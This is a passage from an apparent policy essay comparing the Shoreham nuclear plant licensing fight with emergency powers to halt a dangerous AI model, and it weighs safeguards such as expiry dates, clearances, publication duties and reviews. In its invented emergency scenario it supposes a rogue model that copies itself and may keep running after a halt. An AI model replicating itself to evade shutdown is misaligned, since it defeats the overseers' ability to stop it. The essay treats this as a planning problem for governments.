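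The NRC licensed Shoreham for full power in April 1989 by four votes to none. The Los Angeles Times' *Shoreham Gets OK to Operate at Full Power* describes it as the first American plant to get a licence on the basis of a company's own emergency plan. By then the company had agreed to sell the $5.5 billion plant for $1 to New York State, which would dismantle it, in return for a decade of annual increases in electricity prices. According to the NRC, the plant had run only at low power and had used about as much fuel as it would in two days at full power.

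The federal government had won most of the legal arguments but did not get a working plant. Overriding the local authorities may even have made them more determined. The Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening* reports that the state tried harder to close Shoreham after the NRC dropped its requirement for local participation.

It is hard to say whether the county made its residents safer, because no accident ever tested whether they could be evacuated. If evacuation was impossible, the county spared them a serious danger, but if it was possible, the county cost them a great deal of money for almost no electricity. The case does show that a national regulator can have clear authority over a technology and still be unable to use that authority without local cooperation.

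### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Suffolk County had influence because the plant needed a federal licence, which depended on an emergency plan. American AI developers do not need such a licence. If Ohio refused to plan for an AI emergency, it would not delay any developer's model and would leave its hospitals less prepared.

A reactor also stays where it is, so planners can work out which way the wind usually blows and which schools lie within ten miles. In July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed more flexible planning zones tailored to each plant's design, which makes sense because engineers can estimate how much radioactive material a particular reactor might release. Planners can't draw a zone like this around a model that copies itself. Apart from those in Nevada, the hospitals in the invented emergency are at least 2,000 miles from San Francisco, and no official in Cleveland or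 Atlanta would have known beforehand that this model was a local risk.

It is also harder to be sure that an AI model has been stopped than a reactor. Operators can shut a reactor down and then concentrate on cooling it, but officials who stop every known copy of a model may have missed one, so the danger may remain.

The notification rule would be easier to apply to AI. A nuclear operator tells local agencies about an emergency within minutes, while SB 53 gives an AI developer 24 hours even if lives are in imminent danger. Even without licensing models, a government could require developers to agree in advance whom they will call in each state and to test the telephone numbers. Such a requirement would have given Ohio, Georgia and Nevada up to four hours to back up their records and send staff to the pumps.

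### Additions to any design, and what they cost

Some safeguards would help whoever leads. One is an expiry date, which stops an emergency power from continuing just because nobody has ended it. In Australia, a national emergency declaration lasts for up to three months, and the Governor-General can extend it by up to three months at a time. A halt on a model could have a much shorter limit, such as the 72 hours suggested for California.

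The power may lapse while people still need it. The emergency provisions of America's 1950 civil defence law ended in June 1974, and Congress had not renewed them when Reagan gave FEMA its new role 14 years later. An automatic restart could be worse with a rogue model, because an undiscovered copy might still be running when the 72 hours were up. It would be safer if the deadline forced a court or the legislature to decide, and the halt stayed in place for the day or two this takes, though a company with a harmless model would lose those extra days of business.

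Security clearances would let state officials hear secret warnings before the public can. The National Homeland Security Consortium praised FEMA for granting clearances to state emergency managers and wanted it to grant them faster. But an official in Georgia who learns a secret at seven o'clock gains very little if they may not repeat it to a hospital. The consortium therefore wanted federal agencies to release much more information in unclassified form. A useful secret warning would come with a sentence the official may pass on, such as "disconnect this type of pump controller now".

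Clearances also take staff time. States lack the "float" of spare personnel that, according to Stockton, the Defense Department can assign to other posts. Having two cleared officials in each state, so that one could always answer the telephone, would require 100 people. Funding them would be cheap for the federal government, but without federally funded replacements, the loss of two experienced managers would be noticeable in a small state.

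A duty to publish would require the lead to give the public its reasons for ordering a halt, or for refusing one. It would have been useful when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic its secret letter in June. However, publication can help attackers if it describes a flaw that utilities have not yet repaired. Within a day, the lead could publish the time of the order, its legal basis and the kind of danger, and it could add the technical details once most users have installed the repair. Companies may still report less frankly if they expect their reports to be published, so the duty works better with compulsory reporting than with voluntary reporting.

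An independent review should follow every halt, even if the danger turned out not to be real. CNAS sensibly proposed a permanent mechanism for learning lessons from AI incidents, but left open who would run it. In Australia, the official who coordinates the response also evaluates it afterwards. That person knows the case best but has an obvious reason to judge the response leniently. Outside reviewers avoid this conflict, but in AI they would be hard to hire. They would also know how events turned out, and might blame an official for a decision that was reasonable given what was known at eight in the morning.

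Reviewers should examine a sample of the reports on which the lead took no action, as well as the halts, because the more serious mistakes are the real dangers it missed. Without that sample, nobody could estimate how often this happens, and the 30 per cent in the earlier calculation would remain a guess.

Joint exercises are the most expensive addition and probably the most useful. The National Homeland Security Consortium wants a national exercise simulating an attack by another country, involving all ten FEMA regions at once, along with the Defense Department, states, localities and important companies. An AI version would also need AI developers and cloud companies. It would take hundreds of people away from their normal work, and an honest exercise would produce a list of weaknesses to keep secret from attackers and pay to fix.

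An exercise has to include the people who would make the decisions in a real emergency. In the 1986 Shoreham test, federal employees stood in for local officials, with instructions not to make decisions or take command. FEMA could watch the company's staff run bus routes and traffic points, but it could not find out how the county's leaders would behave in an accident. An AI exercise in which junior staff played the governor and the head of the regulator would not show how those officials would behave either, and it would leave out the argument over whether to cut off the hospitals' cloud service.
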